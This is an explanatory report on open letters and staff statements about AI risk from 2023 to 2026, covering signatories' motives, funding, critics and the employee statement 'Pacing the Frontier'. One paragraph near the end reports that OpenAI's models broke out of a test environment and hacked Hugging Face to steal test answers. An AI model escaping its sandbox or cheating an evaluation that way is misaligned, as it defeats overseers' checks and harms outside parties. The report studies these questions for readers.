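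The remaining worries were about the companies. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators, the workers who remove violent and disturbing posts from social media, often in poorer countries and without psychological support. He also objected to companies making vast amounts of money from taxpayer-funded science. Reiner thought a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest countries, and that everyone else was "just walking blindly into that situation". Perilli didn't want people all over the world to use an AI shaped by the outlook of one young man at a top university.

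### How many of them feared extinction?

Struckman and Kupiec write that "a few" of the 37 people they heard from shared the letter's focus on existential risk, and that many were far more preoccupied with present problems. They give no figure, but "a few" could reasonably mean three to eight people, or 8 to 22 percent.

Others stated the students' finding more strongly when they repeated it. Will Knight wrote in WIRED, as quoted by MIT News, that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity". By the end of the year, the finding had become a claim about what signatories believed. In the Techdirt article *2023*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote that many of them "did not actually believe AI poses an existential risk" and had wanted to draw attention to other dangers.

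Struckman and Kupiec wrote that many interviewees were not "primarily concerned" about existential risk. Those interviewees could still have thought the risk was real, so the interviews don't show that they rejected it. Vardi told them that "doomsday is not upon us", but added that he was not saying whether it was coming. He wanted people to deal first with the "clear and present danger". It would be a mistake to count him as either believing or disbelieving in existential risk.

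Some signatories rejected the idea that AI was about to surpass people. Winfield told UWE Bristol that he was not worried about systems like ChatGPT becoming more intelligent than humans, because they have "no understanding whatsoever" of what they produce. Gary Marcus disagreed with people who expected machines to improve themselves beyond human control in the near future, according to NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). He was more afraid of "mediocre AI" in the hands of criminals and terrorists. Both were talking about current systems or the near future, though, and Marcus added that with future technology "things could well get worse".

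The concerns people discussed in the spring of 2023 were a poor guide to which statements they would sign. In his interview with the students, Barto talked about practical concerns such as engineering, propaganda and badly chosen objectives, but he later signed the extinction statement. Bengio said he signed the pause letter mainly because of the threat to democracy from misuse and the concentration of power. He wrote that he did not agree with much of what people had written about existential and long-term risks, and that harm to people alive today was "much more tangible". He signed the extinction statement about two months after the pause letter appeared. He may have become more worried in between, or he may have thought all along that a less certain danger still deserved to be a global priority.

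Other worries fit neither category. Baldi told Murray that the main reason for seeking a moratorium was the danger nobody had foreseen. He asked what would happen when many language models could cooperate or compete, or when AGI could design political and economic systems. These developments would not necessarily lead to extinction, but they go well beyond phishing and fake news, so a survey that made him choose between "present harms" and "existential risk" would misrepresent his view.

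Struckman and Kupiec may also exaggerate how much the signatories' concerns differed from the letter's. They describe its authors as concerned about existential risks, and signatories who worried about misinformation and jobs as having different reasons. But the first two of the letter's four questions are about propaganda and jobs. The Future of Life Institute cites 12 works in support of the letter's opening claim, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* but also *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of large language models. Vardi and Barto could both find their concerns in the text. Signatories who, like Winfield, thought that machines were nowhere near outsmarting people did have to overlook part of the letter.

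### What the signatories wanted instead

Many of the interviewees' worries were about products already on sale, but the letter asked companies to pause the training of new ones. If every company had complied, people could still have used GPT-4 to write phishing emails, and chatbots would have kept presenting themselves as coaches. This may partly explain why many signatories cared more about regulation than about the pause.

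None of them thought society could leave AI entirely to the free market. Winfield and Vardi rejected the idea that regulation necessarily stifles innovation. Winfield said, for example, that regulation had made aviation both innovative and safe. Beyond that they disagreed widely. Perilli wanted outsiders to be able to inspect models, but warned against rules so burdensome that nobody would bring a model to market. Rosman saw no need for the public to have access to very large models, and suggested that regulators might limit the size of models trained on certain subjects. Isola would have been more comfortable if AI development took place only in research, though he admitted research and industry are hard to separate. Barto wanted strong regulation of industry, but none that would hold back researchers.

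Vardi, Isola and one anonymous respondent mentioned, with varying certainty, controlling advanced AI as strictly as nuclear and biological weapons. Vardi's mention of it is surprising given his remark about doomsday. People who thought mainly about present dangers could evidently support very strict controls, so it is hard to tell from their worries which measures they would accept.

Koppel took a stronger position than anyone else quoted on the subject. He thought that a six-month pause was much too short and that developing any system more powerful than GPT-4 was unsafe. He argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

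All of the respondents were excited about some part of AI, and most worked in the field. Isola looked forward to new drugs, and Rojas hoped that AI would make education more widely available. The letter also promised a long "AI summer" in which people would benefit from existing systems.

The interviewees agreed more about the culture of computer science than about laws. Anderson was uneasy about courses that teach students to use deep-learning software without explaining how it works. The philosopher Steve Petersen of Niagara University wanted technical universities such as MIT to require some philosophy, because people working hard to make a technology powerful have little time to think about what to do with it. Barto thought researchers should put more effort into making AI systems explainable. He remembered being excited in the early days of reinforcement learning when a program did something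 unexpected, but said such surprises no longer seemed "so cool" now that these systems were available to everyone.

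## Did business interests or funding influence the letters?

Some signatories had money at stake when they signed, but nobody has shown that commercial motives explain the two letters of 2023. The early signatories interviewed for Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023) said they wanted to slow down a careless industry, but interviews are little help here because anyone who had signed to hold back a competitor would be unlikely to admit it to two students. Critics have looked instead at who stood to gain and who paid the organisers. The evidence is better for some of their accusations than for others.

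### Do warnings advertise the product?

A warning that AI could end humanity implies that AI is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a map of the arguments in the debate, lists several ways critics think this helps technology companies. In the critics' view, the warnings make products look sophisticated and encourage investors to fund a race to build the strongest system. They also think the warnings lead frightened regulators to listen to executives, and that these regulators may conclude that only the companies can help them.

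The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accused the pause letter of "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the abilities of the thing it attacks. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they pointed out that the letter relies on OpenAI's own GPT-4 paper for its claim that AI is becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". OpenAI had publicised the model's scores on exams written for people, which are a poor measure of how useful it is at work. That was a fair criticism of the evidence available in March 2023, whatever later models could do.

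As an explanation of motives, though, the publicity argument fits the extinction statement much better than the pause letter. Goudarzi (2023) named Altman and Hassabis before any other signatories when she reported on the extinction statement for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, so their companies certainly got attention from it. The pause letter asked OpenAI to stop its most important work, and nobody from the company signed it in the first days.

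Funding for generative AI nearly octupled between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, according to figures from the AI Index, an annual statistical report, cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found no evidence that warnings caused the increase. They think it more likely that ChatGPT's success both attracted the investors and alarmed the people who wrote the letters. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

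Swoboda and colleagues also observe that industries with dangerous products, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system able to outwit people would be valuable for much the same reason it would be dangerous, whereas causing cancer doesn't make cigarettes more useful. An AI executive could therefore gain from advertising the danger of a future product, if customers and regulators still trusted the current one.

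### Would regulation protect the largest companies?

Regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors. If every developer had to pay for a $2 million audit, for example, OpenAI would barely notice the cost, but a start-up might have to close. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, warns that platforms that are quick to call for regulation often play a decisive part in writing it, and so get laws that "entrench incumbents" and "suppress competition".

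People can sincerely support rules that lead to this kind of regulatory capture. Economists illustrate this with the old American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers because they could sell illegally while the legal shops were closed. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. On this theory, the professors who signed could be sincere and still help the companies.

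The texts of the two letters give this argument only limited support. The extinction statement proposes no rules. The pause letter does ask for audits and certification, which could burden small developers, but its main demand would have applied to the few companies able to train a model stronger than GPT-4. Swoboda and colleagues cite a later Californian bill on catastrophic risks that also focused on the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it could burden the state's AI companies and overlooked the dangers of smaller models.

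Specialists in AI policy seem more afraid that companies will escape regulation. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in the United States for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss.

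A more plausible commercial reason to sign the extinction statement is to influence which AI risks get attention. A company can endorse a warning about future systems and appear responsible while still resisting copyright or surveillance rules that would affect its current products. The statement didn't commit OpenAI or Google DeepMind to anything, so their executives' signatures are weak evidence of sincerity, although an executive who was truly frightened would have found it just as easy to sign.

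Industry influence on AI policy is well documented beyond the letters. For AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, researchers at Trinity College Dublin reviewed 100 articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and reported 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture. They chose events at which companies had strong reasons to lobby, so the total doesn't show how common capture is elsewhere, or whether signing letters is part of it.

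### Did some signatories want to slow OpenAI down?

The pause letter would have helped OpenAI's competitors if AI companies had obeyed it. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis raised this objection within days, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*. GPT-4 was thought to be the most powerful model, so a halt to training anything stronger would have stopped OpenAI while others caught up. Spinellis noted that many signatories worked for companies that could benefit.

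Tegmark told Reuters that it was "quite hilarious" to suggest that Musk was trying to slow the competition. He said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that it was "not about one company". The signatories' employers are weak evidence of whether business interests influenced the letter. Microsoft employees signed, for instance, although Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and stood to lose from a pause.

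The suspicion is strongest for Musk. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and he set up a competitor, xAI, at about the time he signed. According to The Next Web, he valued xAI at $250 billion when it merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026.

Musk answered questions about the letter under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Lopatto and Robertson, who covered the trial live for The Verge, report that OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. This might explain why he saw no duty to disclose the company, but not why he signed. He also conceded that if the profit motive endangers AI safety, the problem applies to xAI too. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made a similar point, telling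 his lawyers that despite the risks he described, Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space" (Fortune, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, 2026).

There is also evidence that Musk's concern was real. He gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research in 2015, eight years before xAI existed. When the pause letter came out, he predicted that the leading developers would ignore it. If he believed that, he could not have expected to gain much time from a pause, though he might still have welcomed the bad publicity for OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the jury was not deciding why Musk had signed the letter. He could easily have both feared AI and wanted to beat OpenAI.

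Even the worst interpretation of Musk's conduct would reveal little about the letter's other 31,809 signatories. His signature mattered because newspapers put it in their headlines, and many readers thought of the letter as his.

### Who paid the organisers?

Musk's funding strengthened that impression. His foundation gave the Future of Life Institute €3,531,696 (about $4.2 million at the time) in 2021, making it the largest donor the institute listed, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Reuters first called the foundation the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor".

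In 2021 the institute also had an endowment of about $666 million, more than 150 times the Musk Foundation's contribution that year. With that much in reserve, it could risk offending Musk. But nearly all of the endowment came from a single gift of cryptocurrency, so critics are right that one rich person's decision can greatly affect which warnings the public hears.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is the best published research on the wider network. It describes an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge, which grew out of several overlapping movements. These include effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-term future is a moral priority. The paper also examines how the community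 attracts people and spreads ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues also describe large-scale funding in 2022 from the Future Fund, the grant-making body of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Many of its grants went to organisations and media projects that spread the community's ideas. That November, four months before the pause letter, FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. But the people it had supported stayed active in companies, universities and policy organisations.

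This is good evidence that a few wealthy donors helped build the field. It does not show that they shaped the letters, because Ahmed and colleagues did not study the lists of signatories. Nobody knows what proportion of signatories belonged to this community or had received its money. Later papers can make the evidence seem more abundant than it is. For example, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) refers to the "outsized policy sway" of a small group, but it is summarising Ahmed and colleagues.

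Shared beliefs can also hold a community together without help from donors. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed the connections among more than 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers mostly stayed within their own groups. Researchers on both sides may prefer colleagues who care about the same problems.

Critics of longtermism suspect that its followers care more about imagined future people than living ones. The philosopher Émile Torres told Popular Science that longtermists had promoted AGI as "messianic", persuaded billionaires to invest in it, and then panicked at the speed of progress. But people don't need to be longtermists to sign, since extinction would kill everyone now alive, and signatories such as Moshe Vardi wanted to deal with present dangers first.

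### Why did researchers cited in the pause letter object?

Some of the people whose work the pause letter cited in its support protested against it. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and that paper's four listed authors published a reply on 31 March 2023. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

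Gebru and colleagues thought talk of "powerful digital minds" shifted responsibility from companies to machines. They wanted laws that would make companies document their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted people AI already affects to have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output. Their complaint that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" was too strong, since the watermarks they welcomed are a response to one of those harms, but the letter contains nothing about underpaid workers or artists.

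Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters that the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI". She worked for Hugging Face, an AI company, so she could be accused of having a commercial interest too. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher cited in the letter, had argued that existing AI could worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. She found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about misinformation after misinformation had reportedly increased on Twitter under his ownership.

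Tegmark answered that a citation meant only that the person's work supported a particular sentence, and that the institute took short-term and long-term risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, whom the letter also cited, stood by its contents. The protest shows that readers should not have taken the 12 citations as 12 endorsements, but it doesn't show that the institute misquoted anyone.

### Do distant risks distract people from present ones?

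Several critics went further and argued that the pause letter would make present problems harder to solve. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Narayanan called long-term concerns valid, but wrote in a tweet quoted by Techdirt that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert attention.

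Kapoor and Narayanan gave examples of what they thought was missing from the letter. It asks whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, but they worried more about people trusting chatbot answers that were wrong by accident. For example, the news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. The letter also warns of losing control of civilisation, while they pointed to chatbots that could already be tricked into leaking confidential data. They also feared that alarm about powerful models would lead companies to keep those models secret, making it harder for outside researchers to fix such flaws.

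Swoboda and colleagues tested the distraction argument in two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk has effects such as more hype, more influence for executives, or laws aimed at future systems. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. They found little support for either step. When such talk was common, Newsom signed bills against deepfakes, and President Biden issued an executive order that covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Erich Grunewald, who argued in *Attention on existential risk from AI* that public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations working on it had held steady or grown.

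Trends like these can't rule out distraction, because attention to present harms might have grown faster without the warnings. An experiment can address this by showing the warnings to only some people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

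The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

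Reading about existential risks raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which rose slightly in the first experiment. All the groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested (*p* = 0.051). No such drop appeared in the third experiment, which had a larger sample.

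The study is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about bias or misinformation. But the critics were mostly worried about regulators, journalists and funders. A survey participant can rate two dangers as equally serious, while a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on how lawmakers divide their time or how funders divide their research budgets.

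Extinction may also be a poor subject for monopolising public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### How could anyone tell sincere signing from strategic signing?

AI could be as dangerous as Altman and Musk said even if both profited from saying so. Motives matter more, though, when signatures are the only evidence readers have. The extinction statement contains no argument that readers could check, so it depends heavily on its signers' credibility.

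Many of those people were academics with no AI product to sell, which makes commercial motives less likely, but academics also need funding. Gebru and colleagues called AI professors "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", and ten of the 17 experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described academic capture as a means of industry influence. Yet a professor who depended on OpenAI or Google for funding would have had a good reason not to sign the pause letter. AI safety researchers had a reason to sign, because the letter asked for more public funding for their field. A useful study would compare the funding of signatories with that of similar researchers who did not sign.

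Personal sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than a job title. Hinton left Google mainly to criticise the company freely, though at 75 he gave up less than a younger researcher would have. People can also show sincerity by supporting binding rules that would cost their own company money, or by keeping the same view after they sell their shares or change employers.

If signatories to the pause letter mainly wanted to hurt OpenAI, employees of its competitors should have signed at higher rates than its own staff. They seem to have done so at first, but this isn't decisive, because OpenAI's employees may have agreed with the letter and been afraid to say so. Whistleblowers later alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety.

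Private messages from the time would reveal more, and lawsuits have made some of them public. In a 2015 email filed as an exhibit in Musk's case, Altman discussed plans for the laboratory that became OpenAI and mentioned a "regulation letter", apparently a public call for AI regulation. He offered to leave Musk's name off it, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." The two men were evidently willing to choose signatories for the effect their names would have. But they were considering the letter before OpenAI had any products to advertise or protect.

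## Which employees of AI companies sign, and why?

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and three-quarters of them gave their names. The second letter was much safer to sign because it demanded nothing from their employers and several of their bosses had signed it too.

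### The Right to Warn letter

Eleven of the 13 signatories of the 2024 letter worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. They listed dangers from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Laws protecting whistleblowers did not help much, since they mostly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signatories asked the companies for four commitments:

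- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have already earned
- to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
- to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

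None of these commitments would have slowed the development of AI. The companies would have given up some control over what their staff said, and the people who signed anonymously seem to have taken this conflict seriously. Four of the six anonymous signatories still worked at OpenAI. The only other current employee to sign, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name.

Thirteen people are too few to show what staff in general thought, but some of them signed again. Nanda also signed Pacing the Frontier, as did a William Saunders and a Daniel M. Ziegler at Anthropic, who appear to be the former OpenAI employees of those names. Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton of Google, who had signed both letters of 2023, signed it too.

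### What Pacing the Frontier asks for

Pacing the Frontier says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control. Society "may need the option to buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace.

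The signers do not ask anyone to slow down now, as Stan (2026) pointed out on launch day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The statement also doesn't specify what the tools would be, or how fast progress would have to become before anyone used them. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but commented that "much more clarity will be needed" about what pacing means. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some experts have in mind something like nuclear arms control, in which each side can check that the other is complying.

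Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose that two companies each score 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it scores 1 and its rival scores 4. Each company then scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and score 2, although both would prefer 3. If each could verify that the other had slowed down, they could agree to slow down together.

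Companies might struggle to arrange this themselves. Stephanie Chan of Google says one obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A government could make such an agreement legal and apply the same rules to everyone.

Some signatories want to go further than the statement. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Luke Bennett of Anthropic thought there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Micah Carroll of OpenAI wanted the world to be able to impose even an indefinite ban on AI development at short notice. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had spoken to many signatories and that "they don't want a pause", though this can't be true of all of them.

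### Who is on the list?

The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly half of all the signatories worked for Anthropic. The shares of anonymous signatories in the table come from a hand count and are approximate.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the list | Signed anonymously | Left a public comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | about 24% | 22 people (4%) |
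| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | about 18% | 15 people (5%) |
| Google | 191 | 17% | about 35% | 16 people (8%) |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | about 18% | 14 people (23%) |
| Others | 18 | 2% | about 17% | 3 people (17%) |

The number of signatories is a poor measure of how popular the statement was inside each company, because the companies differ greatly in size. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its 533 signatories would be 10 percent of that workforce, and probably a slightly larger share of the staff it had in July. OpenAI's 330 signatories would also be 10 percent if the company had about 3,300 employees, and a smaller share if it had more. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so fewer than 0.2 percent of them signed.

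The comparison with Google is unfair because most of its employees don't work on advanced AI. Dividing by the number of people who build or study AI models would be better, but the list doesn't show which signatories do that work. Hundreds gave only an employer, and many others gave the title "Member of Technical Staff", which covers several kinds of job. The list also includes recruiters, sales staff, a lawyer and a content producer, so Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, wrongly described the signatories as more than 1,000 AI researchers.

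The people at the top of the list are mostly senior scientists. John Schulman of Thinking Machines comes first, followed by Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, is fourth. Anthropic's Dario Amodei is seventh, and is the only one of the four large companies' chief executives on the list. The first 20 names also include Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google, and Jan Leike and Chris Olah, two well-known safety researchers at Anthropic.

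The list grew slowly after the launch. The Pacing the Frontier website later showed 1,171 names, and by 2 August Willison reported 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, a former chief scientist of OpenAI. About 86 percent of the 1,324 had signed by the end of the first day. The pause letter gained most of its signatures after its launch, probably because anyone could sign it, whereas many of the employees eligible to sign Pacing the Frontier evidently knew about it before the public did.

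### What reasons did they give?

Only 70 of the 1,134 signatories (6 percent) left a public comment, and they aren't typical of the rest. Meta's employees were 5 percent of the signatories but wrote 20 percent of the comments, while Anthropic's were 47 percent of the signatories and wrote 31 percent. People with strong or unusual opinions may also be more likely to comment, and people with something awkward to say about their employer may be less likely to.

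The most common reason commenters give is competition. By a rough count, 22 of the 70 mention a race or the pressure to keep up with rivals. Jon Wolverton of Google thought that competition pushed companies to do as little work on catastrophic risks as possible, even though most of the industry's leaders put the chance of disaster uncomfortably high. His colleague Swante Scholz worried that Google itself was making the race worse. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic made the case for a global agreement: "We can't do this unless everyone does."

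The commenters disagreed about China. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily and an arms race with China was the greater danger. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and opposed slowing down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google was more hopeful and wrote that China had shown a desire to cooperate on safety. All three could sign because the statement calls for an "international effort" without naming the countries.

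Thirteen commenters mentioned automated AI research, the subject of the statement, and some described it from their own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Anthropic's Claude, wrote that the models did more of the engineering and experiments every month. Alex Cloud, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that he had been writing his own code a year earlier but now gave Claude instructions and let it run the experiments. An anonymous colleague wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance "past our control in two years or four", while many politicians still suspected that claims about its abilities were marketing.

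These accounts are useful evidence that AI was speeding up work at the companies, because the writers had seen it happen. They are weaker evidence about what would come next, and Joseph did not know where the acceleration would stop.

About ten commenters wanted society to have more time to adapt. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI said that people had spent longer than anyone could remember building laws and institutions to govern human intelligence, and wanted the option to spend some time doing the same for AI. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely, but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. He also thought a slower pace would help people cope with economic and cultural shocks.

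Several researchers wanted more time for their own field. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on safety at Google, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters". Ethan Perez of Anthropic described safety teams sprinting every few months to prevent new dangers, and he expected that they would eventually face problems that would take longer to solve.

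Misuse comes up less often, in about six comments. Dawn Song of Meta wrote that AI agents could now find and exploit real software flaws, and that criminals could use this ability for large-scale attacks. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the best models' cybersecurity abilities, but feared that even moderately capable models could attack poorly protected hospitals around the clock.

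About seven commenters wrote explicitly about human survival or humanity losing its power, although the statement doesn't mention extinction. Only "a few" people raised such concerns in Struckman and Kupiec's interviews, too. But the 2026 comments are often only a sentence or two long, so leaving these concerns out is even weaker evidence that a commenter doesn't have them.

Only one of the 70 commenters, Walker Smith of Meta, mentioned a recent accident that Huxiu described as the trigger for the statement. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. The break-in may have persuaded others to sign, but most of those who commented described worries that did not depend on it.

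### What made signing easier or harder?

Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed Pacing the Frontier on the day it came out. Anthropic noted in its announcement that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Employees of these two companies who signed were therefore supporting a policy that their employers also supported, whereas most Right to Warn signatories had criticised their current or former employer.

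The endorsements came too late to explain most of the signatures, unless employees knew about them in advance. But staff at Anthropic could see that signing would not put them at odds with their boss. They may even have felt some pressure to sign, though it wasn't overwhelming, since roughly nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign.

Signing anonymously let people support the statement without attracting attention. Google had the highest share of anonymous signatories, at about 35 percent. Its official account had said nothing about the statement when Huxiu published its report, so staff there had less reassurance than those at Anthropic or OpenAI. Meta doesn't fit this explanation, because only about 18 percent of its signatories were anonymous even though its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an objection on launch day. He argued that warnings of doom and centralised control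 of AI were more dangerous. Meta's signatories may have signed before he spoke, and the employees who feared him most may not have signed at all.

Almost a quarter of Anthropic's signatories hid their names even though Amodei had signed, so fear of an employer can't be the only reason for doing so. Some may have been worried about future employers or strangers on the internet, or may just not have wanted to appear on a public list.

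A long list of colleagues' names also makes signing easier. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped for a similar effect between companies and countries. He wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in each one see that the others want to slow down too.

Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are missing from the captured list, but neither opposed the idea. Altman said he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI. Two weeks before the launch, Hassabis had proposed an American-led international body that could slow the industry if necessary. Microsoft and Amazon, which had backed the letter defending open models four days earlier, barely appear on the list. OpenAI later signed that letter too. A company can endorse both texts without changing its plans, because neither would restrict it.

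### The staff warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who signed Pacing the Frontier, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, six weeks after the letter, having decided that working in the industry was no longer acceptable. He trained models at Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought their safety work was inadequate, though he did not accuse them of faking it. He also thought that researchers saw the dangers but carried on because a competitor would otherwise move faster, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone.

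Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had signed the same statement in July, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Unlike Coxon, he decided to keep working at Anthropic.

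Hubinger's reply is stronger evidence of sincerity than a signature, because he admitted that his employer lacked a solution to a potentially fatal problem while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon quit his job and said he was leaving the industry. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon denied his warning was a "marketing stunt". But sincere people can be wrong. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman calls predictions that AGI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, and argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that AI has not shown that it can keep improving itself without people.

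Coxon's posts spread far more widely than either staff letter. Huamani reported that they reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Klainerman reported 170 million views within days. Huamani mentioned only two current Anthropic employees who publicly agreed with Coxon. Many others may have agreed privately, but the size of the audience is not evidence that they did.

More current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke publicly later that month, in video statements collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters article published in The Jerusalem Post, describes the statements. Nanda put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more and called this "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI who had signed Pacing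 the Frontier, described the companies as racing "kind of blindfolded". Participants also said that companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution, which would give ambitious employees a reason to keep quiet. The speakers had volunteered for a safety group's project, so their views can't be taken as representative of their colleagues' views.

Geoffrey Irving, a participant who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, challenged the main assumption behind Pacing the Frontier. He said that the companies were exaggerating how far this was "a pure coordination problem", and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". In the example of the two companies, racing always scores higher, but a company that thought its own models might kill everyone could reasonably give racing a lower score. Whether that company would help by slowing down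 alone depends on how much of the danger comes from it, and how much would remain if its rivals carried on.

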